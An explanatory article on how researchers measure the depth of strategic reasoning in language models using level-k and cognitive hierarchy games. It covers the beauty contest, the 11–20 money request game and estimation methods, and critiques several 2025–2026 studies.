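# How strategic reasoning depth in language models changes with model size and thinking time

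## What strategic depth means and what can be scaled

Strategic depth is the number of times a player works out a best reply, starting from a naive guess about what the others will do and replying to the previous answer at each further step. Economists have measured it in people since the 1990s, mostly with simple number games, and most people stop after one or two steps. Researchers now run the same games on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. They want to know whether bigger models, models trained to reason, or models with more time to think take more steps. This matters because people already ask these models for advice on negotiations and investments. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, point out that users of a shallow model may lose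 money to users of a deeper one.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The game below comes from a 2001 experiment by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, which *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) analyses. One player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

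| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 45, 66 | 82, 31 |
| Upper middle | 22, 14 | 57, 55 |
| Lower middle | 30, 42 | 28, 37 |
| Bottom | 15, 60 | 61, 88 |

A best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. For the row player, Top is the best response to either column. The column player's best response depends on what they expect the row player to do. If the row player picks at random, Right is better, with an average payoff of 52.75 compared with 45.5 for Left. If the row player has noticed that Top is best, Left is better, with a payoff of 66 compared with 31 for Right.

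Top and Left together form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In the experiment, 92 percent of row players chose Top, but 36 percent of column players chose Right, as we would expect from people who took one step and stopped, plus a few who picked at random. We can't learn more from this table, because everyone who takes two or more steps picks Left. Measuring greater depths requires a game in which further steps lead to different choices.

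### The beauty contest

The best-known ladder comes from the "beauty contest" game. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. In the laboratory version, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

A player who thinks the others choose at random expects their average to be about 50, so the best reply is about 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way should choose 22.2, and the next steps are 14.8, 9.9 and 6.6, shrinking toward 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, gives a short proof. If the highest number anyone chooses is above 0, two-thirds of the average must lie below it, so whoever chose it would do better with a lower number.

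Levels are counted from an assumed non-strategic choice, the level-0 anchor, which here is 50. A player could instead start at 100, the top of the range, and rule out first the numbers that could never win and then those that no sensible opponent would choose, lowering the upper limit to 66.7 and then 44.4. To check the starting point, Nagel also ran the game with multipliers of one-half and four-thirds, and concluded that 100 was not plausible for most subjects.

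Two models turn the ladder into something a researcher can fit to data. In the level-k model, a level-k player believes that everyone else is exactly one level lower, and plays the best response (BR) to that:

a(k) = BR(a(k−1)), which in the beauty contest gives roughly a(k) = 50 × (2/3)^k

This makes a level-5 player oddly sure that the room is full of level-4 players. The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues softens the belief. A player who takes k steps thinks the others are a mixture of all the lower types, in their true relative proportions. The share of h-step players that a k-step player expects to face is

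g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h below k

where f is a Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!, and its single parameter tau (τ) is the average number of steps in the population. With tau at 1.5, a two-step player expects 40 percent of the others to be at step 0 and 60 percent at step 1. The expected average is then 40, and the player says 26.7. Under level-k, a player who also takes two steps says 22.2. So a reported depth means little until we know which model produced it.

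### How many steps people take

Nagel ran the two-thirds version with 67 students in four sessions. They played four rounds, and each round's winner received 20 German marks (about $13). The average first guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Nearly half of the guesses fell near step 1 or step 2, and only 6 to 10 percent, depending on the multiplier, lay at step 3 or beyond. Guesses dropped in later rounds, but the most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. Nagel found that a simple rule, in which players adjust toward what would have won the last round, explained the drop better than deeper reasoning did.

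Camerer and colleagues fitted tau to 24 sets of beauty-contest data and got a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (Their introduction calls 1.61 the median, but the 24 estimates in their table average to 1.61.) In 60 games of other kinds the median was 1.55, and they suggest 1.5 as a working value for new games. Estimates varied widely between groups, from 1.0 for company chief executives to 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled the estimate in one comparison.

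The human baseline also depends on the statistical method. Camerer and colleagues report a tau of 1.1 for Nagel's two-thirds data, using the value that best reproduces the average guess. Kader and Lee fitted the same data by maximum likelihood, with random noise around each step's guess, and got a tau of 0.00, with a confidence interval extending to 1.09. I would therefore distrust any claim that a model reasons "two steps deeper than humans" if the model and human figures come from different estimation methods.

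A player's guess depends on what they believe about the other players as well as on what they can work out. The best choice against Nagel's students was about 25, near step 2. A brilliant player who judged the others correctly would have guessed roughly that, and a player who recited the equilibrium would have lost.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) separated the skill of working out successive best responses from the skill of knowing how many to work out. They told models how deeply the opponent reasons, so that only one depth was correct, and tested four models from 2026 at depths up to 10. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro hit the exact depth in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 percent, but it was within one step in over 90 percent. Its individual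 best responses were right, but it took the wrong number of them. When the models instead had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, all four scored under 3 percent in one of the games.

### What "deeper" can mean

Reasoning "more deeply" can mean at least three things: taking more steps of reasoning about other players, finding a more accurate equilibrium, or looking further ahead in a game with many moves. Looking ahead relies on backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move back to its first. A model can improve at any one of these without improving at the others.

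A model can play an equilibrium strategy without reasoning through any steps. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, which had perfect accuracy on famous textbook games. On freshly generated payoff tables without names, it came close to equilibrium in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three, and 2 percent with five. "Close" means low exploitability, so the players could gain little by switching to best responses. The model had probably memorised the textbook answers.

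A model can also answer near equilibrium because compression has damaged it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that a small Qwen 2.5 model guessed about 0.9 in the beauty contest when its weights were compressed to four bits, and about 44.5 when they were compressed to eight. The 0.9 is therefore not good evidence of ten steps of reasoning.

In some games, a model could also perform every thinking step correctly and still score zero on equilibrium accuracy. Camerer and colleagues describe three games in which no number of steps leads to the equilibrium strategy, although people often chose it.

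Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models on both the beauty contest and a game that calls for looking ahead. In the beauty contest, guesses mostly fell as the models grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as they would with more steps of reasoning, but the 32-billion model answered 44.44 every time. The other game was a ten-round public goods game, in which four players put tokens into a shared pot. A token kept always pays its owner more than a token given, so the only selfish reason to give is to encourage others to give later, and that reason vanishes in the last round. Human players give somewhat less in that round. Apart from a single result that Teo treats as noise, none of the Qwen models did, even when the instructions made the final round explicit. These models date from 2024, and Teo notes that a 2026 benchmark of stronger models did find last-round defection.

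### What can be increased

Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Larger models usually have more and wider layers. More layers allow more operations in sequence, while wider layers mostly allow more operations in parallel and more stored knowledge.

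The amount of serial computation a model can do in a single pass grows more slowly than its parameter count. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of dependent operations in one pass. For Google's Gemma 3 family, the bound rises from 4,490 at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, so 27 times the parameters allow about 2.6 times the depth. They also find that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, likely have lower depth than dense ones. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) concludes from theory that adding layers is much more efficient than adding width for problems that require sequential work, though width may matter more for problems that depend on knowledge. A model's generation, training data and maker are separate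 from its size but tend to change along with it.

Reasoning training makes a model more likely to write useful intermediate text, called its "chain of thought", before it answers. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to break a problem into steps, try different approaches and catch its own mistakes. This doesn't change the model's number of layers. In a beauty contest game, the chain of thought might contain the other players' likely guess, the reply to that guess, and the reply to that reply.

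The content of a model's reasoning chain contributes to its accuracy, at least on some tasks. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that on problems they call maximally serial, any transformer, however it was trained, falls to chance once its chain is replaced by text that doesn't depend on the chain's content. They also erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. The distinction between reasoning-trained and standard models has become less clear, however. Kader and Lee note that newer standard models have probably learned from the output of reasoning models, so a recent model labelled "standard" may still have had some reasoning training.

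The thinking budget is the amount of reasoning text a model may produce before it answers, counted in tokens or set by an effort level. Raising it does not change the model's parameters. Each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through its layers, so a longer chain allows more sequential steps, and later steps can use earlier results. The benefit also depends on whether the extra tokens go into one long chain or many short ones. *Let Me Think!* (2025) constructs a task, deciding whether points in a network are connected, on which lengthening a single chain can be exponentially more powerful than running several independent chains. A model may also stop long before it uses the whole budget.

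Theory doesn't settle whether a model needs written steps for a problem as short as the beauty contest. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates that one proven limit on single-pass reasoning would start to apply to Qwen models at an input length of around 10^(10^34) tokens, while an ordinary test problem has a few hundred. A model may well be able to work through five levels of reasoning in one pass, especially when the formula 50 × (2/3)^k gives the answer directly. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that the depth a reasoning model can reach depends on its compute budget, its context length (how much text it can handle at once) and its training data. This prediction still needs to be tested by changing one of these factors at a time.

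### The order of work

To test a claim that some model "reasons more deeply":

1. Decide which meaning of "deeper" the claim uses, and write down the exact models and their release dates. Most published depth studies tested models well behind the strongest of December 2026.
2. Choose a game in which every depth you care about leads to a different action. Include a freshly generated version that the model can't have memorised.
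3. Check that the model understands the rules and can best-respond when told what the others will do. Kader and Lee asked each such question 25 times. In one two-player guessing game, some standard models got the best-response questions almost entirely wrong, and the study left them out of that game.
4. Collect many independent answers (Kader and Lee used 100 per condition) and report how many were readable. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-32B gave valid output only 8 percent of the time, so its near-zero score says almost nothing about its reasoning.
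5. Estimate depth with one method for models and humans alike.
6. Vary size, reasoning training and thinking budget one at a time, and record the tokens actually used.
7. Compare payoffs against specified opponents, since a deeper answer can earn less.
8. Look for other explanations of any gain, such as memorised answers, prompt wording or output format.
9. Only then forecast what a larger or longer-thinking model will do.

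## Choosing a game in which each depth produces a different action

A player's choice can show how many steps of reasoning they took only if a different number of steps would have led to a different choice. Many familiar games don't meet this condition. In some bargaining games, a player who takes two steps makes the same choice as one who takes none.

### Levels that coincide

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 to reason recursively about other players. One of their tests was a negotiation in which two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has private values for the items, and whoever gets more value from the agreement wins. Agents using the recursive prompt won 59 percent of these negotiations on average, more than those using any other prompting method in the comparison.

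A win rate can show that a prompt helps, but not how many steps the model took. The proposals wouldn't show it either. Zhang and Sarkar simplify the negotiation to a single round in which both agents claim a bundle at the same time, and each gets what they claimed only if the pool covers both claims. If every item is worth something to both agents, the best reply to a claim is to take everything it leaves. Write q for the pool and s for the bundle that a level-0 agent claims:

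- a(0) = s
- a(1) = q − s
- a(2) = q − (q − s) = s

Suppose the pool holds three peppers, two cherries and a strawberry, and level 0 claims two peppers and a cherry. Level 1 claims the remaining pepper, cherry and strawberry. Level 2 then makes the same claim as level 0. The game is even less useful if level 0 claims the whole pool, because every reply then scores zero and no single reply is best. This derivation covers only the one-round version of the game. The original negotiation used alternating offers, which might carry more information.

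### The distinguishability condition

In August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar turned this requirement into a formal condition. Start from the level-0 anchor and compute each level's best response to the level below. The game distinguishes levels up to depth K if

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

The map from level to action must therefore be one-to-one over the whole range that the researcher wants to test.

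Any game with a finite number of actions can separate only a limited number of depths. Once the sequence returns to an earlier action, it repeats from there. A sequence with n different actions can separate at most the depths from 0 to n − 1, so one round of rock-paper-scissors can separate no more than three levels. The beauty contest has a similar problem if players must choose whole numbers, since levels 9 and 10 both round to 1.

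A short program can check a new game by listing the best reply to every action, then following the replies from the anchor until one repeats. It should also flag ties, because two equally good replies would give one depth two correct answers.

### The 11–20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game that makes the levels easy to tell apart. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra.

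The natural anchor is 20, the largest amount a player can get for certain. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Because 19 is also the best reply to someone who picks at random, the choice of anchor matters little for the first step. The game has no equilibrium in which both players make a fixed request, so players cannot skip the reasoning by naming one.

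Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv. Six percent asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17. The remaining 20 percent asked for less, and many of them described their choice as a guess. Nobody who chose a number from 11 to 15 explained it as five or more steps of reasoning. Even when each depth produces a different action, a guess can look like deep reasoning, so it is worth collecting explanations along with the choices.

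A second group of 72 students played a version in which asking for 20 also won the bonus if the other player asked for 11. The share choosing 19 rose from 12 to 47 percent. These students came from the same classes and received their version at random, so they were presumably as capable as the first group, but more of them probably expected others to stay at 20. Even when each depth produces a different action, a small change in the rules can change the depth a researcher measures.

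The original game gives each level a different action only up to level 9. Players may not ask for 10, so the best reply to 11 is to give up on the bonus and ask for 20, and the sequence then repeats. As *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) points out, a request for 19 could come from a level-1 player or a level-11 player. This ambiguity hardly matters for people, who rarely get past level 3, but it could matter for a language model.

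Zhang and Sarkar therefore changed the numbers. Their players choose from 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for a number exactly two below the other player's and 8 for a number exactly one below. Against 70, choosing 68 yields 92 and choosing 69 yields 77. The correct sequence is 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50, so each depth from 0 to 10 has a different answer. The new numbers also prevent a model from simply repeating the published answer. But a model that works out the first step could get every later answer from the formula 70 − 2k, without thinking about the other player again.

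### Ring 11–20

To make this shortcut harder, Zhang and Sarkar built a game for five players in a ring. They took the idea from Kneeland (2015), who used ring games to study people. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* found that 93 percent of Kneeland's subjects were rational, and that 71 percent were rational and believed that others were.

In Ring 11–20, each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for choosing a number exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and 3 extra points for choosing a number exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player chooses 20, and a player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level lower.

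| Depth | Expected choice of both neighbours | Best reply | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | n/a |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 |

The first three steps each subtract 3. At depth 4, subtracting 3 again would give 8, which pays only 18 even with the larger bonus. Choosing 20 pays 20 with no bonus, and choosing 18 pays 21 with the smaller bonus, so the best reply rises to 18. A model that keeps subtracting 3 will answer 8, 5 and 2 at depths 4 to 6. None of those numbers is in the correct sequence, so the researcher can spot the shortcut.

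Each step in the sequence moves three places back around a circle of the ten numbers from 11 to 20. A model could notice this rule after a jump or two and stop working out payoffs. Unlike in the modified 11–20 game, though, it can't get the rule from the first two numbers. At depth 10 the sequence returns to 20, so Ring 11–20 separates only depths 0 to 9.

### Telling a model whom it faces

A player's choice also depends on what they expect of others, so it gives only a lower bound on their ability. In *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) removed much of this uncertainty by telling human subjects that they faced fully rational computer players. The subjects showed higher levels of rationality than when they faced other people's choices, and their levels were more stable across different kinds of games.

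Zhang and Sarkar instead gave each model an opponent at a specific level, from 0 to 9. The correct reply is one level higher, so the target depths run from 1 to 10. In the "told" condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the "inferred" condition, the model had to work out the level and could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves.

They used the modified 11–20 game, Ring 11–20 and two others:

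- In the All-Pay Auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 and both pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6. Level 0 bids 0, and each further level bids one more.
- In Nash Demand, two players each demand from 1 to 20 out of a prize of 20. If the demands fit within the prize, both players get what they asked for. If they don't, the lower demand gets 80 percent of its amount and the other gets nothing. The correct sequence runs from 20 down to 11, then jumps to 9.

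All four models date from early 2026, well before the strongest models of December. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is dated 17 February. Seroter's *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (2026) announced the Gemma 4 family on 2 April, and Willison's *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) covered the Qwen model's release on 22 April. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 preview now available with open source access* (2026) appeared on 24 April. Each model played 20 times against each opponent level in each game and condition.

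The table gives the percentage of answers at the correct depth. The last two columns show the range across Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro.

| Game | Sonnet, told: exact | Sonnet, told: within one level | Sonnet, inferred: exact | Other three, told: exact | Other three, inferred: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49 | 99 | 81 | 88.5–91 | 80.5–90.5 |
| All-Pay Auction | 54 | 100 | 14 | 87.5–92.5 | 10–18 |
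| Nash Demand | 49 | 91 | 2 | 83.5–88 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41 | 98 | 61 | 71–87 | 55–66 |

When Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek were told the level, their scores in Ring 11–20 suggest that they weren't just subtracting a constant, although Gemma scored lower at depths 9 and 10. When the models had to infer the level, accuracy stayed high in the modified 11–20 game but fell sharply in Nash Demand.

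### Correct steps, wrong number of steps

Sonnet calculated each best response correctly but took the wrong number of best responses. Zhang and Sarkar found this by having another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copy out the numbers that each model wrote for successive levels. A program then counted these numbers and checked whether each was a best response to the one before.

In the modified 11–20 game, for example, a player facing a level-5 opponent should write 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60 and then answer 58. A player who stops one step early answers 60.

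Sonnet's shortfall appeared beyond depth 4, which is also where the prompts changed. The prompts described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", but gave the level as a number from level 4 on. A model that got depths 1 to 4 right and then always fell one level short would score 40 percent on exact matches and 100 percent within one level, which is close to Sonnet's results. Sonnet may have read "Level 5" as the level to play at rather than the level to beat. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth. Using numbers for every level would be an easy way to test whether the wording caused the shortfall.

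This explanation also fits Sonnet's better scores in the inferred condition of the modified 11–20 game and Ring 11–20. There, a model can look for the opponent's most common move and work out a single best response to it, without counting levels.

### Why the inferred scores fell so far

The scores below 3 percent in Nash Demand may mostly reflect how the experiment marked the answers rather than a failure to read the opponent.

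The past moves contained deliberate noise. For opponents at level 1 and above, Zhang and Sarkar drew each move s with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(λ × ũ(s))

where ũ(s) is the payoff of that move against what the opponent expects, rescaled so that the worst move gets 0 and the best gets 1. A higher λ means less noise. The scores in the table use λ = 10, the least noisy of three settings. The opponent's best move is always the most likely one, and the experiment counted an answer as correct only if it was the best reply to that move.

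But the best reply to the most likely move is not always the best reply to the whole history. Under the formula for Nash Demand, a level-1 opponent demands 19 about 41 percent of the time, 18 about 24 percent, and usually something lower the rest of the time. The answer scored as correct is 18, which gets nothing against most of those demands and earns about 5.9 on average. Demanding 15 earns about 10.5. A model that studied the history carefully and chose the more profitable demand would get no credit.

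Level 0 causes a further mismatch. In the told condition, a level-0 opponent in Nash Demand always demands 20, so the correct reply is 19. In the inferred condition, the opponent's past moves are random, but 19 is still treated as the correct answer, even though it earns about 1.7 on average against random demands and 10 earns 9.

The same formula gives the score of an ideal player who knows these probabilities and always picks the most profitable reply. That player would be "correct" about 80 percent of the time in the modified 11–20 game, 10 percent in the All-Pay Auction and almost never in Nash Demand. The models scored close to this in all three games. In the All-Pay Auction, the ideal player would usually bid one more than the "correct" answer, to beat opponents who sometimes bid high. The models were within one level of the "correct" answer in 78 to 90 percent of trials, compared with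 90 percent for the ideal player.

Some of the apparent mistakes were good choices. At depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game, the models chose 70 instead of the "correct" 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 answer. But by their formula, choosing 70 guarantees a payoff of 70, which is more than the average of about 68.3 from choosing 50.

In Ring 11–20, though, the ideal player would be marked correct only about 44 percent of the time, while the models scored 55 to 66 percent, so they must sometimes have replied to the most common move even when another choice had a higher payoff. Accuracy figures also can't show which other answers the models gave. Still, these scores are weak evidence that the models failed to understand their opponents. A fairer test would compare each answer with the reply that had the highest payoff against the 30 moves the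 model saw.

A game therefore needs to satisfy the distinguishability condition, and the best action at each depth should stay the best when a player is somewhat unsure what others will choose. In the original 11–20 game, Arad and Rubinstein calculate that 18 is the best request for anyone who expects more than 52.5 percent of players to choose 19. In Nash Demand, if a player expects the opponent to demand either 19 or 18, demanding 18 is better than demanding 17 only when the player is over 94 percent sure of 19.

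Zhang and Sarkar also examined what the models wrote while inferring levels. Accuracy was higher in trials where a model described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. For DeepSeek, it was 21.4 percent with such a statement and 10.4 percent without. Comparisons across models don't support their conclusion that stronger performers do more of this reasoning. Sonnet did it in only 6 percent of trials, yet its overall accuracy works out to about 21 percent, compared with 17 to 18 percent for the other three. The difference within each model is only a correlation, since a clearer history might lead to both better answers and more statements about the opponent's thinking.

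### Other tests of inference

Two studies give better evidence on whether models can infer how an opponent thinks. Both use repeated games with only two or three actions, so researchers can infer very little about reasoning depth from a single move and need many rounds.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) had models play hide-and-seek against computer opponents whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. One player wins by matching the other's choice, and the other wins by avoiding a match. GPT-5.4 picked the best action in 66.7 percent of decisions when it had to rely on the history, and in 96.3 percent when the researchers told it what the opponent believed, though each condition had only 54 decisions. In a separate test on 24 matches, asking GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's belief before predicting its move made no clear difference. The model seems better at using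 information about an opponent than at working it out.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, report a more encouraging result for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. It played rock-paper-scissors, disguised by renaming the moves J, Q and Z, for 40 rounds each against opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2. Without being told the levels, GPT-5 adjusted its depth to the opponent and did better than the human participants. So at least one model can infer shallow depths from repeated play, though the experiment doesn't show whether it could recognise an opponent at level 7.

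### What the ladder experiment leaves open

Zhang and Sarkar tested depths only up to 10, and Qwen and DeepSeek were still doing well near that limit, so the experiment doesn't show where those two models would fail. The told condition measures whether a model can carry out a given number of steps, so the experiment also doesn't show how deeply a model reasons when nobody tells it what to expect.

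Their diagnosis relies on a single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, made by the same company as Sonnet. The judge only copied numbers and never saw the submitted answers, which limits the room for favouritism, but it could still have misread some of the reasoning. The accuracy scores don't depend on the judge.

The 20 repetitions also provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would, because they share the same prompt and, in the inferred condition, the same history. When Zhang and Sarkar accounted for this overlap, the margins of error on the four models' overall accuracy were typically about four times as wide.

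The experiment can't show whether larger models or longer thinking increase depth. It tested one model from each of four makers, each at a default reasoning setting with the same requested limit of 8,192 tokens. Gemma and Qwen, with 31 and 27 billion parameters, did about as well as DeepSeek's top model in most games, but the three also differ in training and design. Testing the effect of size or thinking time would require running several sizes of one model family, or one model with several thinking budgets, on these same games.

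## Estimating depth from a model's choices

In a game where each depth leads to its own action, a researcher can match a single answer to a depth. But language models often give different answers to the same question, and some answers match no level at all. Researchers therefore collect many answers and fit a statistical model to the whole set:

1. Ask the question in many separate conversations, so that no answer can influence another, and count how often the model picks each action.
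2. Write down the probability of each action at each level, with some allowance for mistakes.
3. Find the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. This is maximum likelihood.
4. Compare the fit with that of a player who picks at random.
5. Report an interval around the estimate.

A mistake in the first step can invalidate the later ones. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their own earlier results on a bluffing game. Because of a 1,024-token limit, the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking had given no visible answer in 1,274 of 1,280 turns. Their software had silently filled in the same move each time, so the "rationality" they had published for Kimi reflected the software's default move rather than the model's choices.

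### Three estimators

**A mixture of levels.** Let α(k) be the share of answers that come from level k. The probability of action a is

P(a) = Σ α(k) × s(k, a)

where s(k, a) is the probability that a level-k player picks a. In the version that Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, use, level 0 picks at random. Each higher level picks its best response with probability 1 − ε(k) and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions. The shares can take any values that add up to 1.

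**The Poisson cognitive hierarchy.** This model of Camerer and colleagues replaces the free shares with a Poisson distribution, so tau alone determines them:

P(a) = Σ f(k) × s(k, a), with f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Tau also sets what each player believes about the players below.

**Truncated quantal response equilibrium.** In this model, players choose better-paying actions more often, but not always:

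p(k, a) = exp(λ(k) × U(k, a)) / Σ exp(λ(k) × U(k, b)), summing over all actions b

P(a) = Σ f(k) × p(k, a)

U(k, a) is the payoff that a step-k player expects from choosing a, given their beliefs about lower steps. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) sets λ(k) = γk, where γ is the precision. At γ = 0 everyone picks at random, and as γ grows, choices approach best responses. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model.

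The precision parameter keeps noise from being mistaken for shallow reasoning. In the payoff table from Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, Top is always the row player's best choice. Suppose a very deep player picks something else by mistake 10 percent of the time. Without noise, the Poisson model can account for those mistakes only as the choices of step-0 players, who pick at random and miss Top three-quarters of the time. The model's share of step-0 players is e^(−τ), so 0.75 × e^(−τ) = 0.10, which gives a tau of 2.0 however deep the player really is.

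### A fit by hand

Now suppose a model plays the column role in the same table 100 times and picks Left 70 times and Right 30 times. (These counts are invented.) The Poisson model predicts:

- Step 0 picks Left and Right equally often.
- Step 1 picks Right, the better reply to a random row player.
- Step 2 and above pick Left, provided tau is above about 0.21, because they expect enough row players to have found Top.

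The probability of Right is therefore f(0)/2 + f(1), or e^(−τ) × (0.5 + τ). The log-likelihood is 30 × ln P(Right) + 70 × ln P(Left), and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Tau | P(Right) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.552 | −74.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.446 | −65.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.338 | −61.4 |
| 2.2 | 0.299 | −61.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.246 | −61.8 |
| 3.0 | 0.174 | −65.8 |
| Random play | 0.500 | −69.3 |

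The best estimate of tau is about 2.2, which fits the answers clearly better than random play does. An approximate 95 percent interval, made up of the values whose log-likelihood lies within 1.92 of the peak, runs from 1.7 to 2.7. With only 30 answers in the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.4 to 3.1. Jia and colleagues collected 30 answers per game, and their main table of depths has no intervals.

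Other counts can produce two peaks. If the model had picked Right 55 times, tau values of about 0.1 and about 1.0 would fit equally well.

The other two estimators don't give a unique answer from these counts. In the mixture model, 60 percent level 0 and 40 percent level 2 would produce 30 percent Right, with a mean level of 0.8, but so would 30 percent level 1 and 70 percent level 2, with a mean of 1.7. In truncated quantal response equilibrium, a precision of 0.05 with a tau of about 2.4 reproduces the same 30 percent, as does a precision of 0.1 with a tau of about 1.8. A two-action game gives only one choice frequency per role, which is enough to estimate only one parameter. Using a game with more actions helps, as does having the model also play the row role, where every step above 0 should pick Top.

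### The anchor

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* that anyone who uses these models must first specify how level-0 players behave, and that this choice affects the predictions for every higher level.

In the beauty contest, moving the anchor from 50 to 100 adds 1.7 steps to the estimated depth of every guess. Teo's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model always answered 44.44. That answer is about a third of a step from 50, which would make the model look barely strategic, but it is exactly two steps from 100, because 100 × (2/3)² = 44.44. The model may have been ruling out numbers that could never win, as some human players might.

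Zhang and Sarkar set the anchor by assuming that the player receives every bonus regardless of what others do, then finding the action with the highest payoff. In Ring 11–20 this gives 20. Kader and Lee also use 20 in the original 11–20 game, but they add a separate type for players who pick at random, so that cautious and confused players aren't put in the same category.

### Ceilings and false certainty

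If the model in the worked example had picked Left all 100 times, every increase in tau would improve the fit. The estimate would have no upper limit, and the software would report whatever value it had reached when it stopped searching.

This probably happened in the results of Jia and colleagues. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1 all have a tau of 4.225 in both games with uncertain payoffs. Four models are unlikely to share a depth to three decimal places. More likely, they gave the same unanimous answers and the search stopped at the same point. In their prisoner's dilemma, every level from 1 up defects, so always defecting is evidence of only one step of reasoning.

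The usual confidence intervals are also uninformative when a model gives the same answer every time. Kader and Lee use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the collected answers, refits the model to each and measures how much the estimate varies. If all the answers are the same, so are all the samples. Their interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the standard beauty contest runs from 2.87 to 2.87, while the one for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking runs from 0.00 to 4.23. The first interval shows only that resampling didn't change the estimate, and a slightly different prompt might still have changed it a lot.

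Pechon-Elkins and Chun handle this better by reporting a one-sided bound when an estimate is at the edge of its possible range. They also resample whole games instead of single moves, because moves within a game depend on each other.

Approximating the predictions can also shift the estimate of tau. For the 11–20 game, Kader and Lee have a player at each step choose one less than the rounded average of the lower steps' numbers. But the bonus requires a number exactly one below the opponent's, so the average is the wrong target. For tau between about 2.3 and 3.6, their rule has a step-3 player choose 18 when 17 pays more. Their estimate for humans in this game, 3.14, is in that range and may be too high.

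### What precision measures

Because γ multiplies payoffs, its value depends on their units. If a researcher switches from dollars to cents and the model's choices stay the same, the fitted γ falls by a factor of 100. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore also report γ multiplied by the average range of payoffs available at each decision.

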